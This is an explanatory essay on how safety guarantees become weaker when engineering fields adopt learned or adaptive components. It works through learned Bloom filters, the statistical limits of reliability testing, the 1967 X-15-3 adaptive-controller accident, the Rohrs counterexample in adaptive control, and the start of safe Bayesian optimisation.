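# How Safety Guarantees Weaken When Engineering Fields Adopt Learned Components

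## What a safety guarantee states and how it can become weaker

Makers of aircraft, cars and industrial plant give safety guarantees for their products. A safety guarantee is an argument, sometimes a mathematical proof, that a system will stay within stated limits. For most of the twentieth century, these arguments dealt with designed components, whose behaviour a person had worked out and written down. A learned component gets its behaviour from data, or from adaptation in operation, rather than from a designer's specification. One example is a neural network that picks out pedestrians in a camera image. A much older example is a flight controller that retunes itself in the air.

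When a field replaces a designed component with a learned one, people tend to keep calling the system "safe", "stable" or "verified", even though the meaning of the word may have changed. It may have gone from a proof about every permitted condition to a bound that holds with some probability, or to a record of good performance so far. How often this happens, and whether anyone announces it, varies by field. Comparing the fields requires a common way of writing down a guarantee.

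### The form of a guarantee

Most guarantees have the form "under assumptions A, for every x in the set X, property P holds." For a lift brake, x is a combination of load and speed, X contains every combination up to the rated load and the speed limit, and P is that the car stops within one metre. One assumption is that the maintenance crew has kept the brake linings thick enough. A reader needs to know all four parts to know what the guarantee covers. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) likewise argues that a claim that software is dependable must be explicit to be useful, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

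An assumption is a condition that a proof takes as given. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that P holds for every x in X, given assumption A. It holds regardless of how likely each x is, even if an adversary chooses x from X. A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that P holds with at least a stated probability, over a stated source of randomness. The source matters as much as the probability, since a bound over randomness the engineer generates, such as dice rolls, differs from a bound over randomness in the world, such as next year's weather. An empirical claim rests on measured performance and on the belief that future conditions will resemble those measured.

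Safety guarantees depended on assumptions long before engineers used learned components. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines the arguments engineers then used for hand-written software and identifies the assumptions behind each. Statistical testing needs test data that match real operation. A good record with earlier products counts only if the new product resembles them. Even a proof of correctness assumes that the formal specification matches what the engineers intended. The guarantee for a learned component should therefore be compared with the earlier conditional guarantee rather than with an absolute one.

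### Five ways a guarantee can weaken

Each place in the template can give way while the name of the guarantee stays the same. An imaginary lift brake illustrates the possibilities.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Every" becomes "most" | The car stops at every load up to the maximum | The car stops at 99.9% of the loads that passengers produce |
| The assumptions become uncheckable | Provided the linings are 4 mm thick | Provided future wear resembles past wear |
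| The property gets narrower | The car stops within one metre | The brake engages within 50 milliseconds |
| The proof covers a part and not the whole | Sensor, controller and brake together stop the car | The controller sends the right command if the sensor is right |
| The proof covers a model and not the running system | The installed brake stops the car | The brake in the equations stops the car in the equations |

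A careful reader will notice when "with probability at least" replaces "for all" in a theorem, but the wording may stay the same when an assumption can no longer be checked. The gap between model and system is the oldest of the five problems. Littlewood and Strigini regard it as more fundamental than mistakes in proofs, because a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. Control engineers call behaviour that a model leaves out unmodelled dynamics. Mechanical designers allow for it with margins, by making a beam stronger than the equations require. Software has no obvious equivalent to these margins, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress.

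A product with a weaker guarantee can still be the better product. Engineers adopt learned components because those components do something well, and a lift with the weaker guarantee in the right-hand column might stop more reliably than one with the guarantee in the left-hand column. The guarantee states what anyone can justifiably claim about the lift before it is used.

### The Bloom filter, before and after learning

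The Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom published in 1970, tests whether an item belongs to a set and uses far less memory than a copy of the set. It is small enough to work through by hand. The filter has m bits, all initially 0, and k hash functions, each of which maps an item to a random-looking position among the bits. To insert an item, the program computes its k positions and sets those bits to 1. To look an item up, it computes the positions again and returns yes only if all k bits are 1.

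A query for an item in the set always returns yes, because no operation changes a 1 back to a 0. The absence of false negatives is a worst-case guarantee that holds for any choice of hash functions. A query for an item outside the set returns a false positive if other items have set all of its bits to 1. When a fraction ρ of the bits are 1, this happens with probability ρ^k. With n items stored, ρ is very close to 1 − e^(−kn/m), so ten bits per item and seven hash functions give a false-positive rate of about 0.8%.

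The bound on false positives is probabilistic, and its randomness comes from the hash functions, which the engineer picks, so it holds separately for each item outside the set. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (Mitzenmacher, 2018) explains that if an adversary who knows the entire set but not the hash functions chooses any outside item in advance, the chance of a false positive is still ρ^k. The rate is the same for any collection of distinct queries chosen beforehand, so an engineer can measure it on arbitrary test items and rely on the figure for different ones.

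Even this textbook guarantee was weaker than its users remembered. Real hash functions are not perfectly random, and anyone who obtains them can search for false positives. Bloom's formula was also wrong. He calculated the chance that one given bit is 1 and raised it to the power k, as though the k bits were independent. Gopinathan and Sergey (2020), in *Certifying Certainty and Uncertainty in Approximate Membership Query Structures*, recount how Bose and colleagues later corrected the analysis, and they give the first computer-checked proof of the exact rate. A filter with two bits, two hash functions and one stored item shows the error. Half the time the item's two positions coincide, so only one bit is 1 and an outside item passes with probability 1/4. The other half of the time both bits are 1 and every outside item passes. The true rate is therefore 0.625, but Bloom's formula gives 0.5625.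 In filters of practical size the difference is tiny, but the formula still understates the false-positive rate.

Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, proposed putting a learned component in front of an ordinary filter. Real sets often have structure that a neural network can learn (phishing addresses tend to look alike). The network gives each item a score between 0 and 1. Items that score at or above a threshold τ get a yes immediately. The rest go to a smaller ordinary filter, the backup, which stores exactly the set members that scored below τ. In a test on phishing addresses, this cut memory from 2.04 to 1.31 megabytes.

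The guarantee of no false negatives still holds. However badly the network performs, every member of the set either reaches the threshold or is stored in the backup filter. This works because the set is finite and known, so the builder can find every member the network misses and add it to the backup. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) points out a new condition, that the data set and the learned function must be fixed before anyone sets up the backup filter. If an operator retrains the network but keeps the old backup, the filter can miss a member.

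False positives cannot be repaired this way, because there are usually far too many items outside the set to list. The overall false positive rate is p + (1 − p)b, where b is the backup's own rate and p is the probability that a query for an item outside the set reaches the threshold. That probability depends on which queries arrive, even when the filter stays the same. In Mitzenmacher's example, the items are whole numbers below one million. The set contains half of the numbers between 1,000 and 2,000, plus 500 others from elsewhere, and the network learns to accept that entire range. The roughly 500 numbers in the range that are not in the set therefore become false positives. They make up about 0.0005 of the queries if queries are spread evenly over the million, and about 0.005 if queries stay below 100,000. If queries come only from the range, every query for an item outside the set produces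 a false positive. (Mitzenmacher's printed figures are lower, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but they show the same tenfold increase between the first two cases.)

An ordinary filter guarantees that, for every outside item, the chance of a wrong yes is at most ε over the engineer's random choice of hash functions. A learned filter guarantees that the chance is at most ε for an outside item drawn from the distribution D, provided that the items that actually arrive follow D. Even if ε is identical, the second guarantee covers most outside items rather than every one, and it adds an assumption about the behaviour of future users. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (Mitzenmacher, 2019), a fuller version of the analysis, proves that the rate of wrong yeses on a test sample will be close to the rate on later queries if both samples come from the same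 distribution, with the chance of a given gap shrinking exponentially as the samples grow. Mitzenmacher writes that the theorem offers "limited guidance" if the kind of query changes after the test.

Kraska and colleagues were open about this. They wrote that ordinary Bloom filters guarantee a false positive rate for any set of queries, whereas they aimed for one "for realistic queries". In their introduction, they concede that machine learning "cannot provide the semantic guarantees we traditionally associate with these indexes". They did not work out how much depends on the word "realistic", but Mitzenmacher did about two months later. He also noticed that the term "false positive rate" was being used differently. In the Bloom filter literature it means a property of the filter, while in machine learning it usually means a fraction measured on a test set.

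The difference matters most in security, where queries are likely to resemble the set. A phishing filter will meet harmless addresses that look like phishing addresses even if nobody is attacking it. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) describes how attackers can also vary a known false positive slightly, or alter the features of a rejected item until the network accepts it. The paper also observes that securing the backup filter does not secure the whole, which is a clear case of the part-for-whole weakening. Learned filters are already in commercial use, and the games company Roblox saved 25% of the cost of some of its database work with them.

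They also show that a field can restore some of a weakened guarantee. Their new designs add cryptographic functions, use modestly more memory, and have proofs that hold against adversaries who choose their queries adaptively. The proofs assume that one-way functions exist, which is a standard belief in cryptography. They also rely on a definition of the learning model that requires every outside item to have at most a fixed small chance of reaching the threshold, over the model's own randomness. The network in Mitzenmacher's example would not meet this requirement, because it always returns yes between 1,000 and 2,000.

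### Why testing cannot replace proof at very low failure rates

When a proof isn't available, measurement is a good substitute if errors turn up quickly, as they do for a filter that errs once in a thousand queries. Measurement is harder to rely on for safety-critical systems, which have to fail far more rarely. Civil aviation's usual limit for catastrophic failures is 10^-9 per hour of operation.

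Suppose a system with a constant but unknown failure rate of λ per hour runs for T hours without a failure. The probability of this is e^(−λT), and the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which that probability is 5%. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand failure-free hours thus support a bound of 0.003 failures per hour. A bound of 10^-9 requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would need 34 years, and a single failure in that time would raise the required total by more than half. The same calculation applies to how many miles driverless cars must drive before their accident record is strong evidence of safety.

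In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that testing could not feasibly show that software meets a target failure probability of 10^-9 per ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour. At that rate, the expected wait for one failure is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with ten thousand. They then examined two ways around the problem.

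One approach was to extrapolate from the improvement that debugging brings. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, a program's failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures.

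The other way was redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion. At one execution per second, the system then fails about once in 10^8 hours. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Knight and Leveson had already run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Even though this system has no learned components, no feasible test can check the independence assumption at the failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail at 10^-5 per hour and fail together at 10^-7. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and a tester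 who concluded that the versions were independent would estimate a system failure rate hundreds of times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief on the evidence. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen a system run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t. To expect a median of 10^9 hours before the next failure, that observer must first see 10^9 hours without one. Prior knowledge can reduce the observation needed, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that analysts should use all of it, since a deliberately cautious bound can mislead when it feeds into later decisions. That is sound advice where the knowledge exists. But in Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who wants a median of a million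 hours and can test for only a thousand must already believe in a median close to a million before testing. The test adds almost nothing, so the belief needs its own scientific basis. A good track record gives weaker support than it might appear to, since ten successes in ten projects, with no other information, leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next will fail.

These limits depend on the system. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day would need little more than a year of testing if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. Under British nuclear guidelines of the period, designers could assume no better than one failure in 10,000 demands from safety-critical software, which 30,000 trials without a failure would support. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that they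 had ever set a fixed numerical ceiling. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The doubt had then shifted to whether testers could trust the test equipment and its method of telling right answers from wrong ones.

A proof covers all of X at once, so it avoids much of the arithmetic of testing, but not all of it, because its assumptions still have to hold in the world. Littlewood and Strigini suggest accounting for this conservatively by estimating the probability that the assumptions are true and counting the system as failing whenever they are not. A correct proof whose assumptions hold with probability 0.99 then supports a failure probability no lower than 1%. Data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false would help, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting it.

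### Safety cases

No single kind of evidence is enough, so engineers often combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It begins with a claim about the whole system, divides that into narrower claims, and attaches to each one the proofs, test results or operating records that support it. A safety case can include a worst-case guarantee for one component and an empirical claim about another, and readers can tell which is which if the writers kept them separate. Combining the evidence is harder. Littlewood and Strigini found that engineers mostly did it informally and often unconvincingly, and that rigorously combining a good development record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more.

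## Adaptive flight control, the X-15 accident and the Rohrs counterexample

Flight control was among the first fields to use components that adapt during operation in machines where a mistake could kill. An aircraft's damping system moves the control surfaces in proportion to an error, such as the difference between the pitch rate the pilot wants and the actual pitch rate. Engineers call the constant of proportionality the gain. The best gain depends on dynamic pressure, the force of the oncoming air, because a tail surface that turns an aircraft sharply in dense air does almost nothing at the edge of space. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, operated at dynamic pressures from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot, and a typical flight lasted only 12 minutes.

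Two of the three X-15s had a conventional damping system, with fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, an adaptive controller that Minneapolis Honeywell had developed for the X-20 space plane. The MH-96 adjusted one gain for each axis by a rule that its designers had written. It used no training data, so it was not "learned" in today's sense. But the designers had not chosen the gain it would use at any given moment, which made its safety harder to argue for in advance.

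### How the MH-96 set its gain

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller worked. The pilot's command went first to a simple electronic model of how the aircraft should respond, a smooth lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller subtracted the aircraft's measured rate of rotation from the model's output, multiplied the difference by the gain, and used the result to move the control surfaces. With a high enough gain, the aircraft would follow the model almost regardless of its aerodynamics.

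Control surfaces take time to move, however, and above a critical gain the corrections come too late and the aircraft and controller oscillate together. The MH-96 used this oscillation to find the limit. A circuit called the gain changer isolated the part of the signal going to the surfaces that lay in the frequency band where oscillation would begin, and compared its amplitude with a preset level. It raised the gain when the amplitude was below that level and lowered it when the amplitude was above. In theory, this would keep the gain close to critical throughout the flight without any measurement of speed or altitude.

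A control loop's gain margin is the factor by which its gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. For a fixed-gain controller, engineers calculate the margin beforehand from a linear model of the aircraft and require a comfortable value. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a NASA Flight Research Center paper in a 1970 conference volume, Thompson and Welsh explain that the MH-96's designers wanted a margin of nearly zero at all times, since that gave the highest usable gain. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, points out that the standard margins do not apply to a controller while it is adapting, because its behaviour is then nonlinear. In the X-15-3, a rule that searched for the edge of stability had therefore replaced a calculated margin. The evidence for the rule was empirical and came from simulators,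 trial flights in an F-101 fighter and acceptance flights in the X-15 itself.

The older guarantee also had gaps. On one flight, the fixed-gain system set the horizontal stabilisers vibrating at their own structural frequency, a typical effect of unmodelled dynamics. The MH-96 used much larger gains, so its engineers had to add a deep filter to prevent the same vibration. The filter's delay caused new oscillations, and the engineers reached a compromise only by lowering the whole range of permitted gains.

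### Sixty-four flights without a loss

Engineers liked the MH-96 because they could design it without accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics, and because it coped with changes to the airframe. In the simulator, it gave acceptable handling even when engineers altered the X-15's aerodynamics so much that nobody could fly the aircraft without it. It was also reliable. In 65 flights, only two persistent faults affected performance, and the pilot noticed just one.

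Pilots rated the two systems about equally for most of a flight, but they preferred the MH-96 outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. With fixed gains, the aircraft often entered the atmosphere still swinging in pitch and yaw, and pilots could hardly damp the swings by hand because their frequency kept changing as the air thickened. The MH-96 had usually damped them before entry. It also let pilots control both the tail surfaces and the small rockets used in thin air with one stick. One pilot wrote that it left time to check the instruments and for "sightseeing". But Thompson and Welsh report that some pilots had been "bitten" by the system and distrusted it, and that all of them were somewhat apprehensive about how much authority it had.

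The gain also often strayed from the critical value predicted by theory. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all contain some energy in the frequency band that the gain changer monitored, so they drove the gain down. Slack in the mechanical linkages could hide the start of an oscillation and let the gain drift too high. Thompson and Welsh call operation away from the critical gain "the rule rather than the exception". This usually did no harm, since even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling.

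Too high a gain was more dangerous. The stabilisers could turn no faster than 26 degrees per second. A large command could saturate the electronics and mask the signals in the monitored band. The gain changer would then detect no oscillation and raise the gain past critical, and the stabilisers would swing back and forth at their maximum speed. The same two stabilisers controlled both pitch and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could use up all the movement available for roll. NASA recorded two flights on which this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

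Before its last flight, the X-15-3 had flown 64 times without a loss. By the rule of three, this record gives a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the chance of losing the aircraft on any one flight, provided the next flight resembles the earlier ones.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Barshi, Statler and Orr give the timeline to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. At 10:30:07, a B-52 released the X-15-3, flown by Major Michael Adams. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wing-tip pod began to arc, putting electrical noise into the aircraft's systems for nearly three minutes.

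The noise drove the MH-96's gains down. This would have mattered little in dense air, but the MH-96 also used its average gain to control the small rockets, switching them on when the gain rose past a 90% level and off when it fell below 60%. Thompson and Welsh found that the noise kept the rockets off for most of the time the aircraft was above the atmosphere. Nothing in the cockpit showed Adams that the rockets were off. Each time he began a scheduled manoeuvre, they happened to have just come back on, and the aircraft responded.

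Adams had meanwhile reported two malfunction lights and switched his main attitude instrument to a special mode for a precision tracking task. The aircraft's heading had begun to drift slowly. At 10:33:05 he changed to the left-hand stick, which operated the rockets directly. He then seems to have read the instrument as though it were in its normal mode, and he turned the nose further away from the direction of flight. At 10:33:25 the ground controller told him he was a little high but in "real good shape". At 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. The aircraft was travelling sideways at close to Mach 5, more than 230,000 feet up.

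A circuit for detecting broken gyroscopes was designed to disconnect the yaw gyroscope when the yaw rate passed 20 degrees per second. It did so during the spin, although the gyroscope was working. The large commands and rotation rates masked the oscillations that normally brought the gains down, and all the gains rose to their maximum.

The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30, in an inverted dive at about 120,000 feet. Seven seconds later the pitch loop became unstable. The gains needed to fall as the air thickened, but the stabilisers were swinging through 20 degrees at their maximum speed, which prevented the gain changer from reducing the pitch gain and left Adams with no effective control of pitch or roll. He could have lowered the gain by hand, but he had no indication that the gain was the problem, and he was under violent accelerations. The aircraft broke up at 10:34:54, and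 Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace flight accident with loss of crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

### Competing explanations

The accident board recommended, among other things, putting a heading indicator in the control room and screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Both recommendations concern disorientation rather than the controller. Barshi and colleagues later found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the boost or the experimental manoeuvres.

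Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, emphasise how failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments combined to mislead the pilot. The faulty motor was an ordinary commercial part that had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and the engineers assumed it would work at all altitudes. Orr and colleagues blame management for not requiring environmental tests of such equipment, and blame the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to alert Adams. But they also conclude that the MH-96's oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that this would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the system when he changed sticks, as he was supposed to.

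Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky give a different account in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008). They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees in heading, left its planned path near the peak and dived while spinning, with the controller oscillating. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a proof of stability, the simulated aircraft completed the flight. They write that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

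That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The modern controller is explicitly designed to handle an unknown loss of effectiveness, and the simulation tested it on that kind of failure. In the real flight, the noise acted through the gain changer and the rocket switching, and a pilot misread an instrument. The simulation did not include such a pilot or reproduce the recovery from the spin. Dydek and colleagues say they worked from the radio transcript because recorded flight data were not available, although Thompson and Welsh had printed a time history of the flight in 1970. The proof covers limits on how far a surface can move, but NASA had identified a limit on how fast it can move. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) still handles only the position limit. Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019) add the rate limit in *Adaptive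 Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* and guarantee bounded behaviour under both.

Specialists still describe the MH-96's defect in two ways. Some call the system stable but not robust, meaning that it worked under the conditions its designers had in mind and failed outside them. In line with this view, Thompson and Welsh write that the system "functioned as designed" but that the design had not considered this combination of events. They add that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", since in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical complications. Dydek and colleagues hold that the MH-96 had no stability guarantee at all, because nobody had proved one. Both descriptions can be true if "stable" refers to observed behavior and "guarantee" to what engineers could show beforehand. A proof would have helped only if its assumptions had included saturation.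 Engineers in the 1960s already had a pencil-and-paper method for analyzing saturation, called describing function analysis. According to NASA, whose engineers re-examined the accident in 2014, this method explains the oscillation, and designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

### The stability proofs and their assumptions

By 1980, control theorists had proofs for several adaptive controllers. To see how such a proof works, suppose an engineer wants to control a plant (the system the controller acts on) whose output y obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u, where u is the control signal. The plant's transfer function is 2/(s+1). The engineer wants y to follow the output y_M of a reference model, 3/(s+3), which responds to the command r three times as fast as the plant does by itself.

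The controller is u = k_r·r + k_y·y. With k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 the plant would behave exactly like the model, but the engineer does not know the plant's coefficients and so cannot calculate these values. The controller adjusts the gains instead. It measures the error e = y − y_M and applies the rules

dk_r/dt = −r·e and dk_y/dt = −y·e.

Let p and q be the distances of k_y and k_r from their ideal values. The error then obeys de/dt = −3e + 2(p·y + q·r). Define V = e²/2 + p² + q². Differentiating V and substituting the rules cancels every term containing p or q, leaving dV/dt = −3e², so V can never increase. The result is a strong worst-case guarantee that the error and both gains stay bounded, and that the error goes to zero, for every bounded command and every starting value.

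The published proofs extended this to more complicated plants. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) examined the assumptions behind these proofs in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The most important assumptions concern the plant's poles, which are the values of s that make the denominator of the transfer function zero. Each pole represents one way the plant lags or oscillates, and the number of poles is the plant's order. The relative degree is the number of poles minus the number of zeros, which are the values of s that make the numerator zero.

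| Assumption in the proofs | Situation in a real plant |
|---|---|
| The relative degree is known exactly | Small lags in motors, sensors and structure add poles that the model omits |
| An upper limit on the order is known | No such limit exists |
| In digital versions, any delay is a known whole number of sampling periods | Small delays of other lengths are always present |
| Nothing disturbs the measured output | Disturbances such as mains hum are always present, even if small |

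The theorems stated these assumptions explicitly, but designers of fixed-gain controllers had never needed the first two. They kept the gain low at high frequencies, where models are poor, and left a margin for dynamics the model missed. An adaptive controller changes its own gain during operation, so a designer can't fix it at a low value in advance.

### The Rohrs counterexample

Charles Rohrs worked out the problem in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finished in August 1982, two years after the last of the main proofs. One of his co-authors, Lena Valavani, had written some of those proofs. Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic pointed out errors in the simulations in the December 1982 conference paper. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) contains the corrected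 figures and appeared in a journal in 1985.

The example uses the plant 2/(s+1) above, multiplied by a factor that the designer does not know about:

2/(s+1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

At low frequencies the factor is almost exactly 1. Its poles, at −15 ± 2i, describe a well-damped response that decays about fifteen times as fast as the plant's own. Many engineers would therefore readily leave the factor out of a model.

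Leaving it out changes which gains are safe. In the first-order model, the loop is stable for every negative value of k_y, however large. With the extra factor, the loop's characteristic equation becomes

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 − 458k_y = 0.

A cubic of this form is stable only if its constant term is positive and less than 31 × 259. The upper bound requires k_y to stay above about −17. The gain starts at −0.65, far from that limit, and a controller fixed at that value would work well, but the adjustment rule contains no information about the limit.

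Rohrs and colleagues first applied the command r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t). At this frequency (√259 radians per second), the true plant lags by exactly 180 degrees, so its output moves in the opposite direction to its input. (The proof depends on the first-order model never lagging by more than 90 degrees.) With the starting gains, the output at this frequency is about 7% of the command and has the wrong sign, while the reference model calls for about 18%, slightly in the direction of the command. To correct the shortfall, the rule increases k_r. This makes the output larger in the wrong direction and increases the error, so the rule increases k_r again. In the simulation, the gains grew steadily and then the whole system became violently unstable, while the gains were still well inside the range that would have been stable if held fixed. With a command at 8 radians per second, where the lag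 is only 133 degrees, the same system settled down.

A designer can avoid certain commands, but not disturbances. The second set of simulations held the command at a constant 2 and added a small oscillation, 0.5 sin(8t), to the measured output. The output seemed to settle, but k_y kept drifting until the loop became unstable. When the extra factor was less well damped, a disturbance one fifth as large destabilized the loop in about the same time.

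The drift is easiest to see with a zero command and a constant disturbance d. The reference model's output is then zero, so the error e equals the measured output, and the rule for k_y becomes dk_y/dt = −e². The gain can therefore only decrease. This is harmless in the first-order model, where all negative gains are stable, but in the true plant it leads to the stability limit at −17.

The time to instability can be estimated by hand. While the drift is slow, the measured output is d/(1 − 2k_y), where d is the disturbance, and integrating the rule gives a time of roughly 7,200/d² seconds. This is about 13 minutes for the disturbance of 3 that Rohrs and colleagues simulated, 22 hours for a disturbance of 0.3, and three months for 0.03. An engineer who tested the controller for a week with the smallest disturbance would see excellent performance and no sign of trouble. The test would provide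 almost no evidence about the following months, because the system's hidden state changes the whole time.

Rohrs and colleagues traced both instabilities to a feature shared by all the algorithms they studied, which multiply two signals, integrate the product, and multiply again. If both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product generally has a constant part, and the integral of a constant grows without limit. A bounded disturbance can therefore produce an unbounded gain. They concluded that engineers could not rely on the existing adaptive algorithms in practice, because instability "can result with high probability". They based "high probability" on their view that every real system has unmodelled dynamics and persistent disturbances, not on a calculation. The claim also depends on nobody limiting the gains or switching the adaptation off.

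### How the field responded

Karl Johan Åström, whose self-tuning regulator was one of the algorithms under criticism, wrote a commentary that the journal printed with the 1985 paper. He accepted that the instabilities were real, but in his analyses of the example he attributed much of the problem to the signals driving it. A constant or very high-frequency command gives the adjustment rule little information about the plant at the frequencies that matter for control. On this view, engineers can still use adaptive control if they supply informative signals and stop the adaptation when those signals are absent.

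Brian Anderson's 2005 review, *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and Their Resolution*, places the counterexample in a longer series of failures. The MIT rule, an adjustment rule from around 1960, sometimes became unstable when engineers made it adapt faster, and theorists took years to explain why. Later controllers showed "bursting", in which a system ran quietly for a long time, broke into oscillation and then recovered. The quiet period was part of the cause, because calm signals carry too little information to keep the controller's gains from drifting.

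Theorists also repaired the proofs, in work that became known as robust adaptive control. One repair stops adjusting the gains when the error is small enough to be caused by disturbance alone. Others gradually pull the gains back towards a fixed value or keep them within a chosen region. The modern controller that Dydek and colleagues tried on the simulated X-15 uses a rule of this kind, from a 1982 paper by Kreisselmeier and Narendra. Once the adjustable parameters exceed a preset size, an extra term pulls them back. In the Rohrs example, a limit that kept k_y well above −17 would prevent the slow drift, but the designer would have to know that value approximately to set the limit.

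The original proofs showed that the error goes to zero from any starting point. The repaired theorems typically guarantee only that the error stays within some bound, provided the unmodelled dynamics are small or fast enough and the disturbances do not exceed a stated size. Rohrs and colleagues noted that an early result of this type, by Ioannou and Kokotovic, held only for a limited range of starting conditions and only when the unmodelled dynamics were much faster than the modelled ones. This weakening was explicit and arguably an improvement, because an engineer may be able to check a limit on size but cannot know the exact order of an aircraft. The limit is still an assumption, as are the error bounds in later controllers that learn with Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting unknown functions.

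NASA returned to adaptive flight control with a neural network in its Intelligent Flight Control System project. A heavily modified F-15 flew with a network that kept adjusting in the air and added corrections to the commands of a more conventional controller. In 2007, John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported flights in which the system simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the aircraft's movable tail surfaces. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but the pilots also experienced a tendency towards oscillation in roll. The tests provided only empirical evidence, and the results were mixed. The pilot could return to the aircraft's ordinary control laws, so safety did not depend entirely on the network. This arrangement is close to what engineers now call run-time assurance.

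The adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket, is closer to the MH-96 and deliberately borrows from it. NASA justified adding adaptive control with a review of launch vehicle failures from 1990 to 2002, which found that better guidance and control might have mitigated over 40% of the failures that began with some other malfunction. A fixed-gain controller flies the rocket, and the adaptive part multiplies its gain by a single factor. The factor rises when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude and falls when oscillation appears at unwanted frequencies.

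Engineers can hold this factor at any value and calculate the classical margins there, which was not possible for the MH-96 in flight. They supplemented these calculations with stability proofs, many randomised simulations and deliberately severe test cases. In 2013 they also flew the software on an F/A-18 through more than 100 trajectories that imitated a launch. In normal flight the factor stays near 1 and the rocket behaves as it would under the fixed-gain controller, so most of the safety argument still rests on the older kind of guarantee.

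## Safe learning control, where theorems use one bound and experiments another

The adaptive controllers of the last section changed their own gains during flight. In the 2010s, researchers in robotics and machine learning began to tune controllers between runs, using a technique called Bayesian optimisation. A program picks a setting, the engineer runs the machine with it, and the program uses the resulting score to pick the next one. This needs few trials, but an ordinary version will also try settings that make a drone crash. Safe Bayesian optimisation tries only settings that the program can show to be safe beforehand. Its best-known method, SafeOpt, has a proof of safety, but experimenters generally used a different bound from the one in the proof.

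### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), an unknown function f gives the true score f(x) of each setting x, and a trial returns f(x) plus noise. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The engineer supplies at least one safe starting setting and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the score can change between settings. The program then repeats four steps.

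1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far. For each setting, this gives a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near settings already tried and large far from them.
2. Compute a confidence interval for each setting, from μ − βσ to μ + βσ. The factor β determines how cautious the program is.
3. Extend the safe set. A new setting at distance d from a safe one joins the set if the lower end of the safe one's interval, minus L × d, is at least h.
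4. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the set. Try whichever of these has the widest interval.

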